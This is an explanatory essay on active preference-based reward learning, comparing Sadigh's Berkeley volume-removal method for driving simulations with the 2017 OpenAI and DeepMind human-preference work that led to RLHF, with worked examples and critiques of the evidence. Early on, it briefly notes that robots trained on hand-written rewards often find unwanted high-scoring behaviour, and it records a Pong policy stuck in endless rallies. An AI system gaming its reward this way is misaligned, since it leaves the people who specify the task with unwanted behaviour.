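# Choosing what to ask: active preference-based reward learning in robotics and human-feedback training at the AI labs since 2017

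## What can a machine learn from being told which of two behaviours is better?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine a task through comparisons. A person watches two short pieces of behaviour, say two ways of merging into traffic, and picks the better one. A program uses a series of these choices to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the machine then looks for behaviour with a high score. In the active form, the program also selects which two pieces to show next, favouring pairs for which the person's choice should be very informative.

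Two groups published versions of this in the summer of 2017. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), from Berkeley, focused on robots and on choosing each question so that a person would have to answer only a few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed how to use the method with deep neural networks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI labs now use to train chatbots, grew out of the OpenAI and DeepMind work. Roboticists kept refining the choice of question, while the labs came to collect answers in large numbers, but in both fields each answer is a single choice between A and B.

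### Why not write the reward down, or show the behaviour?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Someone has to specify that reward. Christiano and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to do this for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, because the reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the robot then often finds unwanted behaviour that scores well.

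The problem remains even for tasks that engineers have studied for decades. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of grasping. There are many published measures of how stable a grasp is, but robots still do better with grasps they learned from a person moving the arm by hand. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by a different difficulty in swarm robotics. The designer knows what the whole swarm should do, but not what reward any single robot should get for its part.

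The obvious alternative is to demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's demonstrations and searches for a reward function that would explain them. It needs good demonstrations, which are scarce when the robot is hard to control. Someone operating an arm with many joints by remote control has to coordinate all of them at once. Some robots have bodies so unlike a human's that people have no natural way to act out the task. Fast movements are also hard to demonstrate. Daniel and colleagues observe that to teach a robot to throw a basketball, the teacher may first have to become good at using the robot to throw it.

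Even when a robot is easy to control, a person's demonstration can differ from how they want the robot to behave. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a Stanford doctoral thesis, cites research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a car that learned to drive exactly like its owner would have learned the wrong reward.

People who can neither write the reward function nor perform the task can often still recognise the better of two attempts, which is all a comparison requires. They also don't have to assign a number to a trajectory, which Sadigh and colleagues list among the things people find difficult.

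### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving. A short piece of a trajectory is called a clip or segment. In a query, a person compares two trajectories and says which is better. The recorded answer is called a label.

The simplest methods for turning labels into a reward function describe each trajectory by a few features, which are measured properties that the designer has chosen, such as speed or distance to the next car. The reward is a weighted sum of the feature values, written w·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for trajectory ξ and w is the list of weights.

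*Alignment and Active Learning in HRI* (Zhao, 2024), a set of lecture slides on human-robot interaction, gives the example of a robot crossing a grid that contains a snack and a puddle. The features, with their weights in parentheses, are the number of snacks (5), the distance from the puddle (2), the distance from the finish (−1) and the number of steps taken (−1). The weights determine how much of one feature makes up for another, so a snack makes up for five extra steps, and one more unit of distance from the puddle makes up for two.

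This set-up keeps the problem small, but the person's answers can only settle the weights. If the designer has left out something the person cares about, such as how noisy the robot is, no number of answers will put it into the reward. The OpenAI and DeepMind group dropped hand-made features for a similar reason. Their tasks were too complex for such features, so they let a neural network compute the reward from raw observations.

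### From a reward to a choice

People do not answer perfectly, so the method needs a choice model: an assumed probability of each answer, given the rewards of the two trajectories. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry or logistic model. Write ψ for the difference between the two trajectories' features, Φ(A) − Φ(B). Then w·ψ is the difference between their rewards, and

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

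When the two rewards are equal, the chance that the person picks A is one half. It rises to 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. Bıyık adds a coefficient that multiplies the rewards. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, they nearly always pick the better option.

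Raters sometimes get even very easy questions wrong because they misclick or look away, but the formula predicts that they never will. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random, which caps the probability of the expected answer at 95%, however much better one behaviour is than the other.

### One answer, worked through

Before the first answer, many sets of weights are possible. A belief is a probability distribution over these sets. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying each set's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescaling the probabilities so that they total 1.

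Suppose a driving task has two features, speed and distance to the next car, and only three possible sets of weights, all equally likely. A person compares two trajectories and picks A over B. In A the car goes one unit faster and keeps one unit less distance, so the feature difference is ψ = (1, −1).

| What the person values | Weights w | Reward difference w·ψ | Chance of answer A | Belief before | Belief after A |
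|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Both, distance a little more | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Distance only | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.269 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The answer shifts the belief towards speed but rules nothing out, because a person who cares only about distance would still have picked A about one time in four. If the answer had been B, the probability of the distance-only weights would have risen to 0.47 instead.

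Each further answer updates the belief left by the previous one. This assumes, as Bıyık states, that each answer depends only on the query and the weights. If the person tires or changes their mind halfway through, the belief will look more certain than it should.

In real tasks the weights can take any value, so programs approximate the belief with a large number of samples. This works for a few weights but becomes very slow with many, which is the reason Bıyık gives for using simple reward functions in most of the thesis. A neural network has far too many weights for the calculation in the table.

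### At most one bit

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison has two possible answers, so it can carry at most one bit. Ten answers that each carry a full bit could single out one candidate among 1,024, and twenty could single out one among about a million.

Actual answers give much less information than this. Three equally likely candidates amount to 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After the answer in the table, 1.47 bits remain, and averaged over both possible answers, the query removes about 0.11 bits. At that rate, it would take at least fifteen answers to identify the right candidate, which two perfect answers could do.

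A demonstration gives much more information than a comparison, since it shows what the person would do at every time step. Daniel and colleagues thought a comparison's single bit was too little and asked for numerical ratings instead. They relied on Miller, who reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people can transmit between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge stimuli that vary along one dimension. In theory, then, a rating carries as much information as two or three comparisons. But Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that people rate noisily and are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones, and a robot's grasp is harder to judge than a laboratory stimulus. Both 2017 groups chose comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues found easier for people than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

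### Doubt about the weights and noise in the answers

In the driving example, the chance of answer A was 0.48 when averaged over the three candidates, so the answer was about as hard to predict as a coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. Only 0.11 bits of that uncertainty came from not knowing the weights. The other 0.89 bits came from randomness in the person's choices. According to the choice model, someone who cares only about speed will pick the slower car 27% of the time, so a researcher who knew their weights exactly still couldn't be sure of their next answer, even after asking the same question a thousand times.

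Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and remains however much data is collected. The difference matters for choosing questions because a query can have a very unpredictable answer and still be useless. If A and B have identical features, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so the answer leaves the belief unchanged. Now suppose A and B differ in the same direction as in the table but ten times as much, so that ψ = (10, −10). The speed-only person almost always picks A, the distance-only person almost never does, and the query removes 0.78 bits of uncertainty on average. The best questions are those on which each candidate makes a confident prediction but the candidates disagree.

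Daniel and colleagues built a version of this distinction into their system. It requested a rating only when the ratio of its uncertainty about a new attempt's reward to its estimate of the rater's noise exceeded a set threshold. Below that threshold, another rating would mostly have reflected the rater's inconsistency.

### Random and active querying

The simplest way to pick queries is at random, ignoring earlier answers. Active querying scores a set of candidate queries by how informative their answers are likely to be, shows the person the highest-scoring one, updates its belief about the reward and scores the candidates again. This takes computing time, and the next question can't be chosen until the person has answered the current one.

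How much a machine gains from choosing its queries depends on the task, and an early test showed that the gain can vary widely. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) compared random with active querying on four simulated control problems. A program that knew a good policy acted as the expert and gave noisy answers. One active selection rule drew two policies from the current belief and asked about situations where they behaved differently. The other, about ten times slower, looked for the query whose answer would change the belief most.

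On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, random querying needed more than 500 queries to match 50 chosen by the slower rule. Many different policies produce almost the same motion on this task, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart, and later pairs tended to repeat earlier ones. Active querying also helped a lot with balancing a pole on a cart. On Acrobot, a two-link swinging robot, it was only slightly better, since random queries found the target policy after 25 answers. It also made little difference on a bicycle-balancing task, because Wilson and colleagues had started every query close to balance, where a bad policy soon becomes obvious, so most random questions were already good ones.

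This evidence suggests that active querying is worthwhile when informative questions are rare in the pool that random selection draws from, and when the active method can find them. In an artificial test by Akrour and colleagues, random selection caught up with their active rule as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, and the approximation behind the rule also got worse.

### What the 2017 papers inherited

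Most of the parts existed before 2017. Akrour and colleagues scored trajectories with a linear function of their features and had a rule for choosing which new behaviour to compare with the best one so far. On Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, their program matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons. Wilson and colleagues used short clips instead of whole runs and allowed for wrong answers, though they modelled the expert's policy rather than a reward. Daniel and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model in alternation, asked for ratings only when the model was unsure, and tried the system on a real robot hand. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their basic approach follows Akrour, their way of putting questions to people follows Wilson, and their selection of queries by the model's uncertainty resembles Daniel's. The Berkeley method shares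 the general plan of narrowing down a set of possible rewards with well-chosen comparisons, and extends it to continuous trajectories among other moving cars or people. Both 2017 groups put their questions to people, whereas Akrour and Wilson had used a program in place of the expert in their experiments.

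## How did the 2017 Berkeley method decide what to ask?

The Berkeley method generates its questions from scratch. For each question in Sadigh and colleagues' driving task, a program computed a traffic scene and two ways for a car to drive through it, and a person chose between the two. The program selects the scene and the pair of trajectories so that either answer will remove as much as possible of the remaining belief about the person's reward. Sadigh's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the derivation and the experiments at length.

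### What a question consists of

Each scene has two cars. The person judges how one car drives, and the other creates a situation for it to respond to, for example by cutting in or braking. The simulator describes each car by its position, heading and speed, which change at each time step according to the car's steering and acceleration. The program chooses where both cars start and what the other car does. It then chooses two sequences of controls for the judged car, which produce trajectories A and B. Because A and B share a scene, any difference between them comes from how the judged car drives.

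A trajectory lasts five time steps, so a single question consists of about thirty control values plus the starting states of the two cars. The program has to find good values for all of them at once.

Sadigh uses five features. The first grows as the car nears the edge of the road, and the second measures its position in the lane. The third is the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, and the fourth measures how well the car lines up with the road. The fifth, for collisions, is a bell-shaped function around the other car, stretched along that car's direction of travel. The program sums each feature over the time steps to get Φ(ξ), and the reward is again w·Φ(ξ), now with five weights.

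Doubling all five weights would not change which of two trajectories has the higher reward. Sadigh therefore restricts w to the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors of length 1 or less, and initially treats them all as equally likely. Length still matters a little because, in the logistic choice model, a longer w makes answers more predictable. Two vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length therefore represent the same preferences, but the longer one predicts more consistent answers.

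### A cheaper way to update the belief

Write I = +1 if the person picks A and I = −1 if they pick B. With ψ for the feature difference Φ(A) − Φ(B), the logistic model gives the recorded answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ψ)). In the actual computation Sadigh replaces this with a clipped version:

f(w) = min(1, exp(I w·ψ)).

If a set of weights agrees with the answer, the exponent is positive, so the function equals 1 and leaves their share unchanged before rescaling. If the weights disagree, the function multiplies their share by a number that falls exponentially as the disagreement grows. For the three candidate drivers from the previous section, who value speed only, both features, or distance only, answer A multiplies the shares by 1, 0.82 and 0.37. Rescaled to sum to 1, the shares become 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, compared with 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19 under the logistic model.

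The reason for the swap is speed. The program represents the belief by a large set of sample points, which it collects with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. The algorithm takes a random walk through the ball. At each step it proposes a nearby set of weights and compares the belief at that point with the belief at the current one. It always moves if the new point is more probable and sometimes if it is less probable, so over time it visits each region in proportion to its probability. It is "adaptive" because it adjusts the size and direction of its steps based on the points it has already visited. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the beliefs at the two points, so the program never has to rescale the belief to a total of 1.

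A walk of this kind works best if it starts at a peak of the belief. With the logistic model, finding the peak would take a separate optimisation after every answer. The clipped function always reaches its maximum of 1 at w = 0, whatever the question and answer, so the walk can start there. Both functions are also log-concave, meaning their logarithms never curve upwards. A product of log-concave functions is log-concave too, so the belief never splits into separate regions that the walk could fail to move between, however many answers come in.

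### Volume removal

Suppose the program multiplies the belief by the probability of the answer and then leaves out the rescaling. The total is now less than 1. Sadigh calls this total the volume, and the amount by which it shrinks is the volume that the answer removes. The program chooses the question by solving

max over scene, A and B of min { E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)] },

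where E is the average over the current belief. The first term is the volume that goes if the person picks A, and the second is the volume that goes if they pick B. The maximum runs over every scene and every pair of trajectories that the cars could really drive.

The program scores a question by the smaller of the two removals because the answer isn't known in advance. In a question where A drives smoothly and B hits the other car, an answer of B would remove nearly all of the belief, so a rule based only on the larger removal would rate the question highly. But hardly anyone picks B, and the expected answer, A, removes almost nothing. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe the minimum as robustness against whichever answer the user gives.

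The weights that give A and B equal reward form a flat slice through the centre of the ball, at right angles to ψ. An answer makes the weights on one side of the slice more likely and those on the other side less likely. A good question has a slice that runs through the middle of the weights that are still plausible, so either answer makes a large share of them less likely.

With the logistic model, the objective also simplifies. The average of 1 − P(A preferred | w) over w is the overall probability that the person picks B, so a question's score is the probability of its less likely answer. The score is at most one half, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely. It doesn't separate uncertainty about the weights from noise in the person's answers.

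The clipped function behaves differently here. Sadigh uses the same symbol for both functions because their shapes are similar, but they can rank questions in opposite orders. The table shows scores for three questions, given the three candidate drivers, before any have been answered. The last column gives the expected information under the logistic model.

| Question | Score with logistic function | Score with clipped function | Expected information (bits) |
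|---|---|---|---|
| A and B identical, ψ = (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Small difference, ψ = (1, −1) | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Large difference, ψ = (10, −10) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The logistic score ranks the useless question first and the most informative one last. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues later proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the top score under this model. The clipped score ranks the questions correctly in this example because it removes volume only from candidates that disagree with the answer, and removes more the more strongly they disagree. The clipped function, which Sadigh introduced to speed up sampling, therefore also protects against the worst questions if the program uses it for scoring as well as updating.

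### Building the question instead of looking it up

Most lists of five feature differences do not correspond to anything two cars could do, so the program cannot solve the easier problem of choosing the five values of ψ directly. For example, a car that goes faster also ends up somewhere else on the road, so its speed feature cannot change while its distance from the other car stays the same. The program therefore searches over starting states and controls, runs them through the equations of motion, and computes ψ from the two resulting trajectories. This ensures that every question compares trajectories the simulated cars can drive.

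The search relies on calculus. With the belief replaced by M sample points, the volume that an answer removes is an ordinary average over those points,

E[1 − f(w)] ≈ (1/M) Σ (1 − f(wᵢ)).

This average depends smoothly on ψ almost everywhere, ψ depends smoothly on the trajectories, and the trajectories depend smoothly on the controls. The program can therefore compute how the score would change if, say, the other car braked slightly harder at the third time step, and it adjusts all the controls together to raise the score. Bıyık and Sadigh use a quasi-Newton method for this, which estimates the score's curvature from successive gradients to choose better steps. The method finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest score possible.

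The program has to draw new samples and repeat the search after every answer, which Bıyık and Sadigh found too slow to be practical with a person waiting.

### What the guarantee promises

Each question aims to remove the most volume immediately, with no thought for the questions that will follow. Planning the whole sequence in advance would be better in principle, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly as it grows. Sadigh proves a bound on how much the short-sighted approach can lose:

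*The algorithm removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, after ln(1/ε) times as many queries.*

An adaptive strategy is one in which later questions can depend on earlier answers. For a 90% guarantee, ε is 0.1 and ln(1/ε) is about 2.3. So if the best adaptive strategy removes a certain volume in 10 questions, the greedy one removes at least 90% of that volume in 23. It removes at least 99% in 46 questions and at least 63% in 10. These are worst cases, and the greedy strategy may do much better.

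The proof relies on adaptive submodularity, a property from Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010). Submodularity formalizes diminishing returns. In their example, each sensor covers part of an area, and one more sensor adds a lot of coverage when there are few and little when there are many. In the adaptive version, someone places the sensors one at a time and sees whether each one works before placing the next. The property holds if the expected benefit of adding a given sensor never increases as these observations accumulate.

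Without diminishing returns, greedy choice can go badly wrong. Golovin and Krause describe treasure hunts in which groups of items jointly encode the treasure's location. A single item may reveal nothing, so a greedy searcher has no reason to pick it up, even though the whole group would reveal the location. Submodularity rules out cases like this, where items are more useful together than their separate values suggest.

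To derive the bound, suppose the best strategy removes volume V in k questions and the greedy one has removed less than V so far. Asking the best strategy's k questions now would bring the total to at least V, so together they would close the gap between V and the volume already removed. Because of diminishing returns, each question is expected to remove at least as much volume now as it would later in the sequence. Some question available now must therefore be expected to remove at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy rule picks one at least that good. In expectation, each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, so after l steps at most e^(−l/k) of the original gap is left, which equals ε when l = k ln(1/ε).

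Golovin and Krause's theorem is about maximising the *expected* benefit, whereas the Berkeley objective maximises the smaller of the two possible removals. Under the logistic model, if answer A has probability p, the smaller removal is min(p, 1 − p) and the expected removal is 2p(1 − p). Both are largest when p is closest to one half, so the two objectives pick the same question.

Sadigh acknowledges that one cannot in general make strict claims about the algorithm's convergence. The theorem assumes that people answer exactly as the logistic model predicts and that the program updates with the logistic function. The program actually updates with the clipped function, for which the algebra in the last paragraph no longer holds. The theorem also ignores errors from sampling and from searches that end at a local maximum instead of the global one. Golovin and Krause allow for imperfect choices,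 and their same guarantee holds with twice as many questions if each question is at least half as good as the best available one. But nobody knows how far below the best question a given search has stopped.

Their theorem also covers a finite set of items, while the Berkeley program searches a continuous space. They prove diminishing returns for answers that rule hypotheses out completely. Sadigh extends this, in one sentence of the proof, to noisy answers, which only make hypotheses less likely.

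Even when every condition is met, the guarantee is only relative to the best adaptive strategy, which must use the same cars and features. If these allow only poor questions, that strategy will do poorly too. The guarantee also doesn't cover how close the learned weights are to the true ones. Under the logistic model, a program can remove half the volume with a question that gives it no information, as the first row of the table shows.

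### Testing it on a simulated driver

Whether the method finds the right weights is therefore a matter for experiment. Sadigh fixed a hidden set of true weights and had a simulated user answer every question by comparing the true rewards of the two trajectories. After each answer she computed

m = E[ w·w_true / (|w| |w_true|) ].

The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine of the angle between a candidate w and the true weights. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. m is the average of this cosine over the whole belief, so it rises only when most of the belief has moved towards the true weights. It starts at 0 because the initial belief is spread evenly over a ball, where opposite directions cancel out. In the three-driver example, if the person cares only about speed, the candidates' cosines are 1, 0.6 and 0. The average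 is 0.53 before the first answer and 0.69 after it.

The cosine suits this problem because it ignores the length of w, which has no effect on which trajectory is better. But it depends on how the designer scales the features, and it doesn't directly measure how well a car would drive with the learned weights. An error in a weight that rarely affects the driving counts as much as an equal error in one that matters at every junction.

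Sadigh compared the full method with two simpler ones. The non-active baseline picked a scene at random, drew two sets of weights from the current belief, and showed the best trajectory for each. This is a fairly strong baseline because it uses everything learned so far and shows only sensible driving. Wilson and colleagues had counted a similar rule as active. The non-synthesis baseline used the volume-removal score to choose from a sampled list of ready-made questions.

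The full method came closer to the true weights than either baseline. Paired t-tests gave t(1999) = 122.4 against the non-active baseline and t(1999) = 35.4 against the list, with p < 0.0001 for both. These values show a very consistent lead, but they don't measure how many questions the method saved. Dividing them by the square root of the 2,000 pairs gives an average lead of about 2.7 standard deviations over the non-active baseline and 0.8 over the list. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from scoring the questions, and a smaller part from generating them instead of choosing them from the list. The p-values are probably too low. Sadigh reports the learned weights after 200 questions, and if a run was that long, the 2,000 pairs likely include many successive measurements from a few runs, which are not independent.

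After those 200 questions, the belief was concentrated near the true values of all five weights. That is a lot of questions to estimate five numbers with a method meant to ask few, and the simulated user never got tired or misclicked.

Another comparison helps explain the gain from synthesis. Sadigh also let the algorithms choose feature differences directly, without having to find trajectories that would produce them. All of the algorithms did better, and active selection still beat the non-active baseline, but synthesis no longer had any advantage over choosing from a list of samples. A list can cover a space of five feature differences quite well, and searching it can't get stuck at a local optimum. But a list covers the much larger space of starting states and controls only sparsely. This fits the pattern in Wilson and colleagues' results.

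### Ten questions to real people

Sadigh then ran a study to see whether people could use the method to arrive at a reasonable reward. Each participant answered 10 questions. This time the program started from a reference belief that already favoured some weights over others, rather than from the evenly filled ball, and the answers then adjusted that belief.

The participants' true weights were unknown, so participants watched the resulting driving and rated it on a seven-point scale. They saw trajectories from three sets of weights: the average of the belief learned from their answers, a slightly altered version of that average, and a heavily altered one. The heavily altered version was a basic check that the learned weights were better than something quite different. The slightly altered version was a harder test of whether small changes would make the driving worse.

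People preferred the driving that came from the learned weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh concludes that the study does not yet show that people can use the method to personalise a car. She attributes this to the limits of the features and the simulator. The similarity may also come from the reference belief, because the program started from it for everyone and 10 answers carry at most 10 bits of information, probably far fewer. None of the three sets of weights was the reference itself, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the program learned from the participants' answers and how much it had at the start.

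### What the design takes for granted

The features have to be right before the first question, because the answers can't change their number or shape. The weight on the collision feature can reflect how much a driver minds being close to another car, but the feature's shape sets the distance at which closeness begins to matter. Two people who differ mainly in that distance may well end up with much the same weights.

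The method also needs a simulator whose equations the program can differentiate and in which it can put the other car anywhere and make it do anything. Sadigh counts this control as a strength because the program can stage a dilemma between two bad outcomes, which ordinary driving data would almost never contain. On a real road, the program couldn't control the other drivers this way. People also see the simulated scene from above, so they judge how a manoeuvre looks rather than how it would feel from inside the car.

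Finally, the method assumes one patient user with stable preferences. The program uses all the answers to estimate a single w, so two people with different tastes would pull the estimate towards a compromise that might suit neither. Adding people would not speed up the basic procedure either, because the program chooses each question only after the previous one has been answered.

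## How did OpenAI and DeepMind use the same kind of answer in 2017?

In the OpenAI and DeepMind method, a policy learns to play a video game or move a simulated robot while a program cuts short clips from its recent attempts and shows them to people in pairs. Their choices train a reward model, a neural network that estimates the reward from what the machine observes and does, and the policy learns to score well on that estimate. The method works even when a program cannot differentiate the simulator's equations or put the machine in a chosen situation.

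### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories, and a person compares them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

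These all run in parallel, so the policy keeps training while people answer, and several people can label the same run.

The reward model changes as answers come in, so the group chose policy gradient algorithms, which change the policy in small steps towards higher reward and had already worked with changing rewards. They also rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding the same amount to the reward at every time step would raise the totals of two equally long clips equally and leave every prediction unchanged.

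### What people see

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two clips are equally good, or they can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards "can't tell" answers.

The two clips usually start from different situations, since the method doesn't assume that anyone can reset the game or robot to a chosen state. This makes the answers harder to interpret, because a clip might look better only because it began in a good position. Contractors had instructions to ignore how that position came about and judge only what happens in the clip. The Berkeley method avoids this problem by starting both trajectories in the same traffic scene.

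Clip length also matters. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that showing people single time steps instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips taught the model more per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, while with longer clips, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The group chose the shortest length at which the time grew this way. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people might instead adjust the length themselves during training.

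### Fitting a network to choices

To predict a choice, the program adds up the reward model's outputs over each clip and uses the difference between the two totals in the logistic choice model, in place of the Berkeley method's w·ψ. Each label applies to a whole clip, but the model has to give a reward for each time step, so it can learn which moments made a clip better only by fitting many comparisons at once. The advantage is that the policy gets a reward at every step.

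Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the total cross-entropy loss over all the labels. For one label, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, it gives A a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B.

The assumption that 10% of answers are random changes p to 0.9p + 0.05, which matters most when the model is confident and the person misclicks. If the model puts A ahead by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss without this correction is about 10, roughly the total for thirty correct answers at 0.31 each. With the correction, the loss can't exceed 3.0, and narrowing the gap slightly barely changes it, so the mistake has almost no effect on the network.

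The result is one best-fitting network, whereas the Berkeley program keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights. The reward model for the robot tasks has two hidden layers of 64 units, with over 4,000 weights between those two layers alone, while the Berkeley program's model has five weights in total. A network of that size can memorise a few hundred answers without learning what they have in common. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept about 37% of the labels out of training to test for this. They adjusted a penalty on large weights so that the loss on these labels stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

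A comparison records which clip was better but not by how much. Christiano and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving the model the exact total reward of each clip instead. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact numbers were hard to fit. On the Atari games, the two kinds of data gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

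### Choosing which clips to show

The program trains three reward models. Each learns from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appear more than once and others not at all. The program rescales each model's output separately, then averages the three to get the policy's reward.

The program samples ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show. Each of the three models predicts the chance that a person would prefer the first clip, and the program keeps the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance. If the models give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.11. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, so the program passes over pairs that every model predicts are toss-ups. Two identical clips would also always get zero, so this rule avoids asking about them, whereas volume removal with the logistic model gives that useless question the top score.

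The three models should agree where the labels determine the answer and disagree where they don't. But three networks are a very small sample of those that would fit the labels, and they can easily share a mistake. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a "crude approximation" and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. Ideally, they write, the program would choose queries by their expected value of information, meaning how much the answer is likely to improve later decisions. Disagreement doesn't measure this, because the models may disagree strongly about two kinds of fall that the policy has already learned to avoid, and an answer would then change little. Zhang and colleagues name a slightly different ideal, expected information gain.

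The program can also choose only from the policy's recent behavior. If a robot has never tried to jump, no pair will show a jump, no matter how useful a person's answer about one would be. The Berkeley program, by contrast, could construct a situation that no car had ever been in.

### How well it worked

For most of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the learner. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also stopped the robot tasks from ending when the robot fell over, because the learner could have inferred from an early ending that something had gone wrong. They could then compare agents trained on human labels with agents trained on synthetic labels, from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, and with agents trained on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

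Eight of the tasks involved simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". With 700 labels per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than learning from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guided the policy better because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

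Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the ant task, where human labels did clearly better. The labelers' instructions put standing upright first, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The seven Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, training with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels eventually brought the policy near that level, but more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the policy improved a lot but never reached it. People gave 5,500 labels per game, and on most games these worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, often performing about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano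 and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at uneven rates, which bunched the labels around a few stages of training.

Human labels failed most clearly on Qbert, where the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. They succeeded most clearly on Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An untrained policy acting at random almost never overtakes, so it can learn little from the score or from synthetic labels based on it. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their labels did much better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score. On both Enduro and the ant task, people seem to have helped by rewarding partial progress that the official reward undervalued.

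In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) call the Enduro result superhuman but say the system didn't work at all on games like Qbert and Breakout. The Breakout claim is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which a policy trained on synthetic labels scored 20, or 50 with enough labels.

The comparisons between human and synthetic labels on single tasks are fairly weak evidence. Each human result comes from one training run, while the synthetic results average three or five, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from run to run. One of the researchers also labelled two robot tasks because time was short.

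The contractors also followed instructions rather than their personal tastes. For the hopper, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, with its height as a tie-breaker. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes and then judge clips using a short list of good and bad events. The experiments show that a network can use comparisons to recover a goal that someone has already put into words.

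### Teaching a backflip

The method is most useful when no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues taught the hopper to do backflips, land upright and repeat, using 900 queries and less than an hour of a person's time. They also taught another robot to move forward on one leg with 800 queries, and an Enduro player to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them with about 1,300. The researchers gave all of these labels themselves, so the results don't show how quickly a newcomer could teach the same behaviors, although Leike and colleagues cite the backflip as something a non-expert can teach.

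*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement, describes the backflip as the product of 900 bits of feedback. The amount was probably smaller, since few comparisons carry a full bit. While the person made these comparisons, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

For comparison, the OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a sum of terms such as height and joint effort. The robot learned to flip, but less elegantly than the one trained with human feedback. This is a single example, judged by the researchers who built the method.

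### Why labels at the start were not enough

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, but the results were poor. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

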